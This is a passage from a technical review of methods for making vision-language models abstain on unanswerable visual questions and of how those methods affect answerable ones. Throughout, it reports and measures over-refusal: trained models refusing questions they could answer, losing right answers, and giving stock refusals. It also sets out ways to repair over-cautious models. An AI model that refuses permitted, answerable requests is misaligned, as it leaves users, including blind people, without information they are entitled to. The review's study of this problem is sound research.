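| 0.2 to 0.8 | Mixed | Correct answer over wrong answer, and refusal over wrong answer |
| Below 0.2 | Unknown | Refusal over wrong answer |

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) uses a single cut-off, treating a question as known if at least seven of ten sampled answers are right. It then trains the model on preference pairs that rank the correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above the model's most confident wrong answer for the rest. The 20,000 training questions have clear images but require encyclopedic knowledge, such as where a landmark is. The results are therefore evidence about refusal training in general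 more than about caution over what an image shows.

A cut-off of seven in ten makes the model more cautious than the +1, 0, −1 scale warrants. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, answering it scores 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. But a sample of ten would contain seven or more right answers only about 38% of the time, so this method would usually train the model to refuse. The cut-off suits users for whom a wrong answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer whose users have a different balance of harm and good should choose a different cut-off.

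### Weighting the pairs by confidence

Wang and colleagues gave every question two pairs, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and used the model's confidence to weight them. They call the method confidence-aware DPO, or CA-DPO, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{conf}\cdot f(p_1)+(1-\text{conf})\cdot f(p_2)\big],\qquad f(p)=\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

For known and unknown questions, the two pairs are identical, so the weights make no difference. A question with confidence 0.9 is known, and its weights of 0.9 and 0.1 both go to "correct answer over refusal". A question with confidence 0.3 is mixed, so "correct answer over wrong answer" gets a weight of 0.3 and "refusal over wrong answer" gets 0.7.

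None of the mixed pairs ranks a correct answer above a refusal. By the reasoning in the illustration, mixed questions can therefore only raise the model's general tendency to refuse, even at a confidence of 0.79, and any reduction has to come from the known questions.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns of figures are averages over four benchmarks of answerable questions outside the training data (A-OKVQA, GQA, MMMU and MMBench). The last column is the refusal rate on BeyondVisQA, a set of unanswerable questions.

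| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 0% | 41.1% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.8% | 2.0% | 40.1% | 56.0% |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 41.9% | 42.2% | 15.9% | 75.3% |
| DPO, mixed pairs prefer refusal to wrong answer | 50.3% | 29.5% | 20.2% | – |
| DPO, mixed pairs prefer correct to wrong answer | 55.1% | 18.6% | 26.3% | – |
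| DPO, both kinds of mixed pair | 52.9% | 20.4% | 26.8% | – |
| CA-DPO | 52.7% | 26.3% | 21.0% | 67.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer to every answerable question, including those it had got wrong, and to refuse only unanswerable ones. This more than doubled refusals on the unanswerable set and caused almost none on the answerable benchmarks, but the model still gave many wrong answers. The "I don't know" version also trained the model to refuse answerable questions in the unknown group, and it reduced correct answers by 17 points.

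The three DPO versions differ only in how they treat mixed questions. Training on pairs with a refusal preferred to a wrong answer led to 29.5% refusals, compared with 18.6% for pairs with a correct answer preferred. This difference is in the direction the illustration predicts. CA-DPO used the same pairs as the last of the three versions, and its weighting turned about 6 percentage points of wrong answers into refusals while leaving right answers almost unchanged. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the weighting changed both refusals and right answers by less than a point, so the choice of pairs seems to matter more than the weights.

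CA-DPO had a false-abstention rate of 26.3%. On average, it reduced wrong answers by about 20 percentage points and right answers by only 6, so most refusals replaced errors. The results varied widely between benchmarks. On GQA, the model refused 13.0% of questions and still gave slightly more right answers than before. On MMMU, it refused 56.7%, and its right answers fell from 34.7% to 19.7%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced right answers by about 20 points instead of 15, so the model chose what to refuse only slightly better than chance. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since most MMMU questions are multiple choice.

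### What imitation costs, and what preferences recover

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* compares SFT alone with SFT followed by one of three preference methods, DPO, ORPO or contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which works without a reference model. LLaVA-1.5-7B could originally answer about 60% of the 3,000 test questions. The prompt did not mention refusing.

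| Training | Right answers, share of all questions | Refusals, share of unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 5% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 82% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9% | 14% |
| SFT, then CPO | 44.4% | 35% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9% | 35% |

SFT made the model refuse most of what it didn't know, but right answers fell by 11.4 points. DPO started from that over-cautious model and more than recovered the lost right answers, but it also removed most of the justified refusals. This may be because about 60% of the preference pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal, a majority that in the illustration would lower the general tendency to refuse. ORPO kept right answers at their original level and refused seven times as many unknown questions as the untrained model, though it still answered about two thirds of the unknown questions.

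The study's main score adds right answers and justified refusals together with equal weight. On this test, SFT scores highest at 67.1%, compared with 60.0% for ORPO, because its 31-point gain in refusals outweighs its 11-point loss in right answers. A developer who chose a method by this score alone would choose SFT, the most cautious one.

The loss in accuracy grew when the prompt also invited refusal. With an instruction to say "I don't know" and two worked examples, the model without refusal training got 45.5% right, the ORPO version 40.0% and the SFT version 27.6%. Testing refusal training and a cautious prompt separately may therefore underestimate how cautious the model becomes when a developer combines them.

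Some of this caution applies to every question. The researchers forced each model to produce the words "I don't know" and measured their average log-probability per token. After ORPO, it rose by 0.17 on unknown questions (from −0.80 to −0.63) and by 0.12 on known ones (from −0.88 to −0.76). About 70% of the rise on unknown questions was common to both kinds of question, much as a change in $b$ would be. The remaining 0.05 reflects better discrimination between them.

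Another test used medical images and counted every refusal as truthful, on the grounds that the base model lacks the expertise to answer. CPO scored 93.9%, but that score can't show whether the model refused any questions it could have answered.

### How many answerable examples are enough

Kim and colleagues, whose refusal training halved a small model's score on answerable questions, also tried adding answerable examples. Their full fine-tuning set had 1,200 items: 1,000 compound questions with one part that the model should decline or correct, 100 single questions that it should decline or correct, and 100 questions that it should answer. They then ran a short stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the pass rate on 1,500 fully answerable test questions.

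| Training | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning without answerable examples | 38% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning with answerable examples | 60% | 64% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 70% | 71% |

Only one item in twelve was fully answerable, but including these items recovered more than half of the lost points in both models. The reinforcement stage recovered most of the rest. The remaining 7-point loss for InternVL3-2B is too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point loss for Qwen2.5-VL-3B could be. The average pass rate on compound questions rose from 10% to 90% for InternVL3-2B and from 11% to 87% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

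The reinforcement method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question, scores each one, and makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Kim and colleagues sampled four at a time, for 80 compound and 20 answerable questions. GPT-5-mini checked each response and assigned the reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the response withholds correctly and its facts are right}\\ 0.7 & \text{if it withholds correctly but gets the answerable part wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails to withhold correctly}\end{cases}$$

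On the question about a spice jar's shape and its illegible brand name, a response scores 1 if it declines to name the brand and describes the shape correctly, 0.7 if it declines but gets the shape wrong, and 0 if it invents a brand, even if it describes the shape perfectly. Kim and colleagues chose the 0.3 penalty for a wrong shape after pilot experiments, to keep a strong incentive to withhold. A developer could reasonably increase it for a model that is already too cautious.

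The stage improved performance on answerable questions even though this reward favours withholding. This is probably because a fifth of its questions were fully answerable, and a needless refusal on one of those presumably counts as handling the question incorrectly and earns 0. Extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Kim and colleagues used all 1,300 examples for imitation instead, the models did worse on fully answerable questions than with the two stages.

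The kind of data used to balance refusals matters as well as the amount. For their MoHoBench training baselines, Zhu and colleagues mixed 5,000 refusal pairs with 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset to prevent over-refusal. But the RLHF-V pairs compare a corrected answer with a flawed one, and under DPO such pairs have no effect on $b$ in the illustration. They help with SFT because the model imitates the corrected answers. A set that is half refusals and half ordinary preference pairs can therefore look balanced but contain no pairs that train a model to prefer an answer to a refusal under DPO.

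Refusals rose steeply with every method tested. The table shows the two InternVL2.5 models' refusal rates on 1,320 unanswerable questions and a judge's ratings, from 1 to 10, of their reasons for refusing.

| Model and training | Refused | Rating of reasons | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 13.1% | 5.10 | 53.2% |
| – SFT | 95.7% | 3.32 | 51.4% |
| – DPO | 96.9% | 4.88 | 52.6% |
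| – ORPO | 96.7% | 3.62 | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, none | 14.3% | 6.52 | 42.3% |
| – SFT | 98.7% | 3.56 | 41.4% |
| – DPO | 89.5% | 6.75 | 42.2% |
| – SimPO | 83.0% | 5.14 | 42.3% |
| – ORPO | 96.9% | 4.27 | 41.1% |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that include imitation, led to noticeably worse reasons for refusing in both models. The models may have learned a stock refusal and applied it without working out what was missing. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure refusals on answerable questions, so the only evidence about them is that accuracy on MMMU fell by less than 2 points.

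In another run, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on questions about COCO photographs only and tested it on images from another source. The model refused 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its MMMU accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 17.0%. Either widespread refusal or garbled output could have caused the drop, and they don't say which occurred. Training with SimPO in the same experiment left MMMU accuracy at 51.2%.

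### Acting on what the model already represents

Sampling answers treats the model as a black box. He and Chen began instead with their finding, described earlier, that a model's internal states can reflect answerability even when its replies don't. They averaged the internal states for answerable training questions, did the same for unanswerable ones, and took the direction from the second average to the first. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

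$$z(x)=\frac{(h(x)-m)\cdot\hat{d}}{s}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's internal state just before it replies, $m$ is the midpoint between the two averages, $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $s$ is the spread of the scores in the training data. A positive score means the state looks more like those for answerable questions.

They computed one direction from the judgement prompt and applied it to states from the direct prompt. Ranking accuracy was about 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as mentioned earlier, and 94% for the 7B version. The models seem to represent answerability in much the same way whether or not the prompt asks about it. But all the questions came from VAD-R, so the direction could partly reflect features specific to that benchmark.

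Their first attempt to use this information trained the internal states under the direct prompt to score as they did under the judgement prompt. It raised the share of VAD-R questions that the 3B model correctly answered or abstained on by less than 1 point, from 76.7% to 77.3%. He and Chen therefore trained the decision itself. With their method, Rep2Act, each response starts with a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and continues with a short explanation and the reply. Three additions to ordinary fine-tuning support this:

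1. A small classifier learns to predict A or U from the model's later internal layers.
2. A margin loss, $\max(0,\;1-t\,(v_A-v_U))$, acts on the scores $v_A$ and $v_U$ that the model gives the two tokens, where $t$ is $+1$ for an answerable question and $-1$ for an unanswerable one. If A leads U by 0.4 on an answerable question, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches 0 once the lead is 1. The same lead on an unanswerable question gives a loss of 1.4.
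3. A contrastive loss compares how probable the reference explanation and reply are after the right token and after the wrong one. It is positive unless the right token makes them sufficiently more probable, which discourages the model from choosing U and then answering anyway.

At inference, the trained model combines the classifier's probability of A with the token's. The 3B version weights them equally, so a classifier probability of 0.40 and a token probability of 0.70 give 0.55. The model answers because the result is above 0.5.

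The margin loss treats answerable and unanswerable questions symmetrically, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. Besides a balanced set of VAD-R questions, they include 1,703 answerable science questions and 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 88.67% of VAD-R questions, up from 59.33%. It abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from fewer than one in five, but the share of answerable questions it attempted fell from 100% to 88.0% (132 of 150). For the 3B version, the share of correct choices rose from 56.67% to 86.33%, while attempts on answerable questions fell from 100% to 86.7%.

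He and Chen also fine-tuned the 3B model on the same task without the decision token, using four styles of example response. The table adds the sensitivity $d'$, calculated from the published rates.

| Example responses | Answerable attempted | Unanswerable abstained on | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no reasoning | 98.0% | 28.0% | 1.47 |
| Short, with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% | 1.51 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% | 1.57 |
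| Detailed, no reasoning | 92.0% | 63.3% | 1.75 |
| Rep2Act | 86.7% | 86.0% | 2.19 |

Adding reasoning to the short responses raised abstention from 28.0% to 73.3% but hardly changed sensitivity, so it mainly made the model more likely to abstain in general. Rep2Act had the highest sensitivity, although with 150 questions of each kind, its lead of about 0.4 over the next best style could be partly due to chance. It was also clearly better than asking the untrained 3B model whether each question is answerable, which gave a $d'$ of about 1.4. For the 7B model, the gain over asking was smaller, from about 2.0 to 2.4, and could be due to chance.

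Both new losses on the model's output helped it choose the right action. With neither loss, the 3B model chose correctly on 73.0% of questions. The margin loss alone raised this to 78.3%, but 11% of the responses then contradicted the model's own decision token. The contrastive loss alone raised it to 78.0%, with contradictions in only 0.3% of responses. With both losses, the model chose correctly on 86.3% of questions.

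A model can abstain at the right times but give the wrong reasons. He and Chen compared Rep2Act with a method that predicts answerability from the model's first output scores and starts each refusal with a fixed phrase. On the 3B model, this method chose the right action 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its responses had correct content, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. When asked for the number on a distant blue billboard, it responded that there was no blue billboard, while Rep2Act responded that the billboard was too far away and out of focus to read.

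Accuracy on POPE, GQA and TextVQA changed by less than 0.7 points in either model. If the models had refused 12% or 13% of those questions, as they did on VAD-R, accuracy would probably have fallen by several points. The extra caution therefore seems to be concentrated on hard questions, where ordinary benchmarks would not detect it.

The ability also transferred poorly to other benchmarks. On TUBench, the 3B model chose the right action 56.8% of the time after training, up from 53.3%, while a model that answered everything would score 51.1%. On UNK-VQA, it reached 55.4%, while a model that refused everything would score 53.8%. Developers will probably need training questions that resemble the ones their users will ask.

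### What happened to the answerable questions

The table compares how the methods affect the model's responses to questions it should answer. The last column shows how often the model withheld an answer when it should have.

| Method and model | Measure on answerable questions | Before | After | Justified refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Right answers | 58.9% | 52.7% | 25.5% → 67.8% |
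| "I don't know" training with SFT, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Right answers (all questions) | 45.8% | 34.4% | 5% → 82% |
| "I don't know" training with ORPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Right answers (all questions) | 45.8% | 45.9% | 5% → 35% |
| KoNA, InternVL3-2B | Fully and properly answered | 77% | 70% | 25% → 92% |
| KoNA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fully and properly answered | 73% | 71% | 29% → 91% |
| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Attempted | 100% | 86.7% | 13.3% → 86.0% |
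| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attempted | 100% | 88.0% | 18.5% → 89.3% |
| MoHoBench SFT, InternVL2.5-8B | Not measured | – | – | 13.1% → 95.7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other. The Rep2Act figures don't show how many right answers the models lost, because an attempted answer may be wrong. KoNA's refusal figures also include its unsafe requests and physical tasks, which don't test visual caution. Developers most need to know whether refusals on answerable questions replaced right or wrong answers, and only the InBoL results show this.

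Even so, among the methods that produced many justified refusals and measured the effect on answerable questions, only KoNA's training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a loss of right answers small enough to be chance. ORPO avoided such a loss, but the model trained with it still answered most unknown questions.

### Repairing a model that is already too cautious

Most of these experiments started from models that answered nearly everything, but a model trained too hard against hallucination refuses too often. Two of the results are relevant to that problem. DPO after SFT restored the lost answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B but removed most of the justified refusals. The reinforcement stage in KoNA did better, raising InternVL3-2B's pass rate on answerable questions from 60% to 70% and its average on compound questions from 88% to 90%. That stage used only 100 examples, which suggests that a small amount of training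 can correct over-refusal if it rewards both answering and withholding.

The following procedure combines the parts of these methods that have the best support, though no one has tested the whole:

1. Collect hard answerable questions that the model now refuses, and sample about ten forced answers to each.
2. Where it is usually right, add a pair that prefers the correct answer to the refusal. Set the cut-off by how much harm a wrong answer would do.
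3. Add a similar number of pairs that prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, using unanswerable questions with similar images and wording.
4. Include the formats in which the model will work, such as yes/no questions, open questions, compound questions and descriptions.
5. Every few hundred updates, measure right answers, false abstentions and abstention recall on separate questions, and stop when right answers no longer rise or recall starts to fall.

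The samples in the first step should come from the current model, because training can change which questions it is able to answer.

The same reasoning applies to hedging. If training has taught a model to write "appears to be" everywhere, pairs that rank a plain correct statement above a needlessly hedged one should reduce the habit. Including pairs that rank the hedged statement higher when the evidence is weak should preserve useful hedges. None of the studies in this section tried this.

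## Adjusting caution without retraining

Developers can change how cautious a model is at run time, without retraining it. The simplest method scores the model's confidence in each answer and withholds answers that score below a threshold. Other methods alter the model's internal activations, give it an extra signal about the image, or make it re-examine the image before it abstains.

### When an answer is worth giving

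Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention is worth 0 and an error costs $k$ points, as in the effective reliability score. If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering is worth $p-k(1-p)$ points on average. That is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when $k=1$ and 0.9 when $k=9$. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average when $k=1$ and −1 when $k=9$.

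The probability $p$ must account for the chance that the question is unanswerable. If there is an 80% chance that the image settles the question, and a 90% chance that the model then reads it correctly, $p$ is 0.72. The model should answer when $k=1$ and abstain when $k=9$.

The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose an overconfident model is right only 70% of the time at that level. This does no harm when $k=1$, because 0.7 is still above the threshold, but when $k=9$ each such answer loses 2 points on average. If an underconfident model reports 0.8 for answers that are right 95% of the time, it withholds them all at a threshold of 0.9, although each would have earned 0.5 points on average.

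### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Because confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, a developer can choose the threshold by experiment:

1. Collect answerable and unanswerable questions like those users will ask, and keep them out of training and final testing.
2. Record the model's answer to each question, its confidence and whether the answer was right. Count any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.
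3. Calculate the average score at each possible threshold, using the chosen $k$, and keep the threshold with the highest score.
4. Check the result on a separate set of questions.

Another approach is to limit the error rate. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) chose the lowest threshold that kept errors among the attempted answers within a set tolerance. A tolerance of 10% is looser than a rule that every answer must have a 90% chance of being right, because very reliable answers can offset doubtful ones. Even so, on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require common sense or outside knowledge, the VLM BLIP2 answered only 3.8% of questions at this tolerance and withheld 94% of its right answers.

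A threshold can only withhold answers. If training has made a model refuse outright, there is no answer to score. The developer would first have to prompt the model for its best guess, then release the guess if the model's confidence is high enough.

### Which confidence signal to use

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Reasoning before the answer can inflate it, and some commercial services don't provide it |
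| Self-check | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is right and take the probability of "yes" | Needs a second pass |
| Agreement among samples | Ask the same question several times and take the share of replies that give the most common answer | Costs several times as much, and misses errors that the model repeats |
| Agreement across rephrasings | Ask the question in different words and count how often the answer stays the same | Needs another model to write the rephrasings |
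| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | Often a poor guide to whether the answer is right |

Token probability works well when a model answers directly, but much less well when it reasons first. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested several open VLMs with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its reasoning approached it. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, the final tokens are easy to predict, whether or not the answer is right. Agreement among ten samples remained a reliable signal when models reasoned, and often became more reliable.

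Khan and Fu measured how well a model's answers agreed across rephrasings of a question. To produce the rephrasings, they gave a small model the image and the main model's answer, and had it write questions that should lead to that answer. Accuracy rose with agreement on all three of their datasets, though least on questions that people had written to fool such models. The method worked even though many of the generated questions were not true rephrasings.

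Stated confidence has performed poorly in several comparisons. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on degraded images. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of up to 0.99, while stated confidence did no better than chance. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests one reason. When the researchers varied the reasoning before the rating, Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training intended to calibrate the ratings.

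The best signal also depends on the model. Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the spread of attention in one layer was a useful predictor of errors in LLaVA-1.5 but close to chance in InstructBLIP, where the probability of the first token worked better. A developer should therefore compare several signals on the held-out questions before choosing one.

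### Strengthening the features linked to abstention

Thresholding acts after the model has produced an answer. *Dr. No*, from November 2026, describes a method that adjusts features found by a sparse autoencoder while the model is still processing the prompt.

1. The researchers made 25,000 multiple-choice questions, each with an "Unanswerable" option. They made 20,000 of these unanswerable by switching the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option.
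2. They kept the questions that the model handled correctly, and picked the three features most closely linked to abstaining and the three most closely linked to committing to an answer.
3. When a new question arrives, the method strengthens the first group and weakens the second by changing the internal state $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_C$ are the combined directions of the abstention and commitment features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The gate $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as the abstention features become more active, so that answerable questions are affected less. By the published formula, $g$ is about 0.88 at the average activity for unanswerable training questions and 0.12 at the average for answerable ones, so a typical answerable question is still pushed towards abstention, but less strongly.

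The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B on a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA. The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low.

| Method | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, abstained | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Threshold on token probability | 31.1% | 44.8% | 36.7 |
| Threshold on self-check | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
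| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Dr. No has the best balance, but its lead over the self-check is narrow, and its 95% confidence interval (38.0 to 39.5) overlaps with the self-check's (36.9 to 38.8). Dr. No also lost about one in six of the model's right answers, so its gate didn't fully protect answerable questions.

A much simpler change, adding a fixed bonus of 2 to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, came close with a harmonic mean of 38.0, although the bonus the researchers selected on validation data gave only 36.3. Randomly chosen features gave 35.6, about the same as no change, so the choice of features matters.

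On MM-UPD, the results depend on what makes a question unanswerable. The table gives dual accuracy, the paired score described earlier.

| Method | Right option removed | Options from another question | Mismatched image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% | 38.4% |
| Threshold on token probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% | 48.1% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 44.4% |
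| Dr. No with instruction to abstain | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

On its own, Dr. No beat thresholding only on mismatched images. It trailed thresholding most when the right option was missing, probably because its features mainly respond to a conflict between the image, question and options. In the earlier example of a blue car with no "blue" option, the image and question fit together.

Adding an instruction to abstain brought Dr. No's average on MM-UPD roughly level with that of thresholding. But on UNK-VQA, the model answered only 4.0% of the answerable questions correctly with the same combination. Dr. No's lead on mismatched images disappeared with a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 50.7% with Dr. No and 55.9% with a threshold based on the spread of token probabilities.

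Dr. No adds about 1% to the processing time, and developers can adjust the model's caution by changing $\alpha$. But the best layer and strength differed between the two benchmarks, so the method, like a threshold, needs tuning for each use.

### Adding a signal about whether the image and question match

*CLIP-UP* (WACV 2026) gives a frozen VLM information from a second model, a CLIP model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. For a multiple-choice question, CLIP-UP joins the question to each option, converts each combination into a list of numbers, and multiplies each number by the corresponding number for the image. The products tend to be high for the right option, and low for every option if the question is unanswerable. A small trained layer turns the products into one extra input for the VLM. For an open question, the method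 compares the image with the question alone.

Only this layer needs training, and fewer than 800 pairs of multiple-choice questions were enough. A second version also trains small add-on layers inside the VLM. The table compares both versions with the best prompt on MM-UPD, where a model had to answer correctly for every order of the options.

| Model and method | Ordinary questions, right | Dual accuracy |
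|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, best prompt | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| – CLIP-UP, extra input only | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| – CLIP-UP with add-on layers | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, best prompt | 86.4% | 70.4% |
| – CLIP-UP, extra input only | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| – CLIP-UP with add-on layers | 85.8% | 79.2% |

Both models improved, but much of the gain may not come from the image–question signal. When the researchers replaced the signal with the same constant for every question, LLaVA-1.5-7B still reached a dual accuracy of 45.3%. The original model scored 0.1% under the standard prompt, which told it to reply with the letter of an option. Most of this model's improvement therefore came from something like a permanent instruction to consider abstaining, and the real signal added about 6 points.

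Open-ended questions were harder. On another benchmark, RGQA, using only the extra input cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions from 68.4% to 39.7%. InternVL3-8B with the add-on layers lost less than 4 points of accuracy on ordinary questions, and its dual accuracy rose from 10.9% to 42.9%.

CLIP-UP targets clear mismatches, so its signal would probably be of little use when the uncertainty is about detail. For example, a question about an expiry date fits a photograph of a milk carton even when the date is illegible. He and Chen found that the question and options alone reveal many of MM-UPD's unanswerable items, which is another reason for caution because CLIP-UP was trained on questions altered in the same ways.

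### Looking again before abstaining

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a system can look for evidence that would confirm it. ReCoVERR, the method that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. If the VLM's confidence in its answer is above the threshold, the system gives the answer.
2. If not, a language model writes related questions about the image, and the VLM answers them.
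3. The system keeps only the replies that are both confident and relevant to the original answer.
4. If these replies support the original answer strongly enough, the system gives it. If they still don't after ten rounds, it abstains.

For example, when asked which flag matched the colours of a bus, BLIP2 answered the UK's, with a confidence of 0.53. Further questions showed that the bus was yellow and blue, so the system withheld that answer.

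With a 10% error tolerance on A-OKVQA, ReCoVERR raised the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered from 25.1% to 45.4%, while the error rate rose from 8.2% to 11.3%. Judging from the published results, lowering the threshold until the model answered as many questions would have given an error rate of roughly 14%, so the extra evidence helped.

With a 20% error tolerance, the share of questions answered rose from 59.3% to 72.7%, and the error rate rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. These figures imply that about a third of the additional answers were wrong. Giving them was worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does four times as much. The overall error rate stayed below 20% only because the original answers' error rate was already below that limit.

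More recent systems examine parts of the image more closely. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) has a VLM zoom in and return the parts of the image that support its answer. A smaller model then scores whether the answer is right, whether the VLM looked in the right place, and whether the answer matches what those parts show. The weighted sum of these scores determines whether the system answers.

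The scoring model was trained on one VLM's answers, but it also worked with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, it let o3 answer 23.1% of questions at a 5% error rate. A similar scoring model trained only to predict whether answers were right allowed no answers at that error rate.

VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, was much harder. Even at a 20% error rate, the method let o3 answer only 11.7% of questions and Gemini-3-Pro 8.1%. These were the best results for each model, but a blind user would still get no answer most of the time.

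Looking again can also replace a right answer with a wrong one if the model examines the wrong part of the image. *SEE* (2026) therefore examines further regions only when the first answer is uncertain, answers the question separately for each region, and weighs those answers against the original by token probability. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) has the model decide after each attempt whether to accept its answer or search a substantially different region.

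In an example from *ZoomLynx* (2026), a model was asked whether a table was longer than a piano. It found the piano, but its second close-up showed a doorframe instead of the table. It then switched to another view of the room, found the table and answered correctly. Abstaining after the failed close-up would have been over-abstention, because the model could answer the question by looking further.

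Telling a model to check its answers can make it more cautious without increasing its attention to the image. When Huang and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to verify its answers on POPE, it said "yes" less often, and its attention to the image fell in 29 of 32 layers. On the easiest questions, the instruction corrected 88 errors and introduced 89. On the hardest, it corrected 198 and introduced 92. Giving the instruction only for the most uncertain 5% to 7% of questions avoided the harm on easy questions but lost most of the benefit on hard ones.

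### How people respond to refusals

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, people preferred false answers to refusals. It also tested whether explaining a refusal helps. Each participant saw 18 replies to general-knowledge questions, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. Some refusals explained that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

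With two refusals, an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. A good explanation doesn't make up for frequent refusals.

Participants also rated the answers the system did give as no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. But a few refusals didn't significantly change their overall opinion of the system. The participants had no personal need for the answers, and the questions involved no images. Someone who needs to identify a medicine might react very differently to a refusal or a false answer.

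### When silence is costly

The threshold at the start of this section treats an abstention as worth 0, but being left without an answer can itself do harm. If that harm is worth $s$ points, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{k-s}{1+k}$$

One participant in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using a VLM, asked where the exit sign was. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct direction, loses 3 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for giving none. It should then answer when its confidence is above 0.5. If it lost nothing for giving no direction, the threshold would be 0.75.

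Medical images can be closer to the opposite case. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) examines whether confidence scores can show which classifications of bowel tissue to trust. If a pathologist can examine every image the model leaves unclassified, abstaining uses little more than the pathologist's time, so $s$ is close to 0 and, with $k=9$, the threshold stays near 0.9. Where no pathologist is available, $s$ would be higher.

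Blind users often have no such backup. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept diaries of their use of an app called VisionPal and asked it 549 answerable questions. The app correctly answered 57.9% of questions about identifying objects, 68.3% of those asking it to verify something, and 77.1% of those about visual features such as the colour of a shirt. It is accurate enough to be useful when mistakes do little harm, but not accurate enough to rely on for medicines.

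The study also found that safety refusals could keep people from information they needed. Sometimes their alternative was to ask a sighted person about something they would rather have kept private.

### What to offer instead of a bare refusal

A model that can't answer the whole question can still describe what is visible. In one of Kim and colleagues' example answers, the model identifies a white game controller in a woman's hand, then explains that it can't confirm the text on the controller because the text is too small and partly covered by her fingers.

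A blind person can often take another photograph, so the reply should also say how to get a better one. If someone asks for the expiry date on a carton, "I can't determine that" gives them nothing to act on. A better reply would be, "This is a milk carton with a date on the top edge, but glare covers the last two digits. Tilt it away from the light and try again." If the model has a reasonable guess and a mistake would do little harm, it can add the guess and mark it as uncertain.

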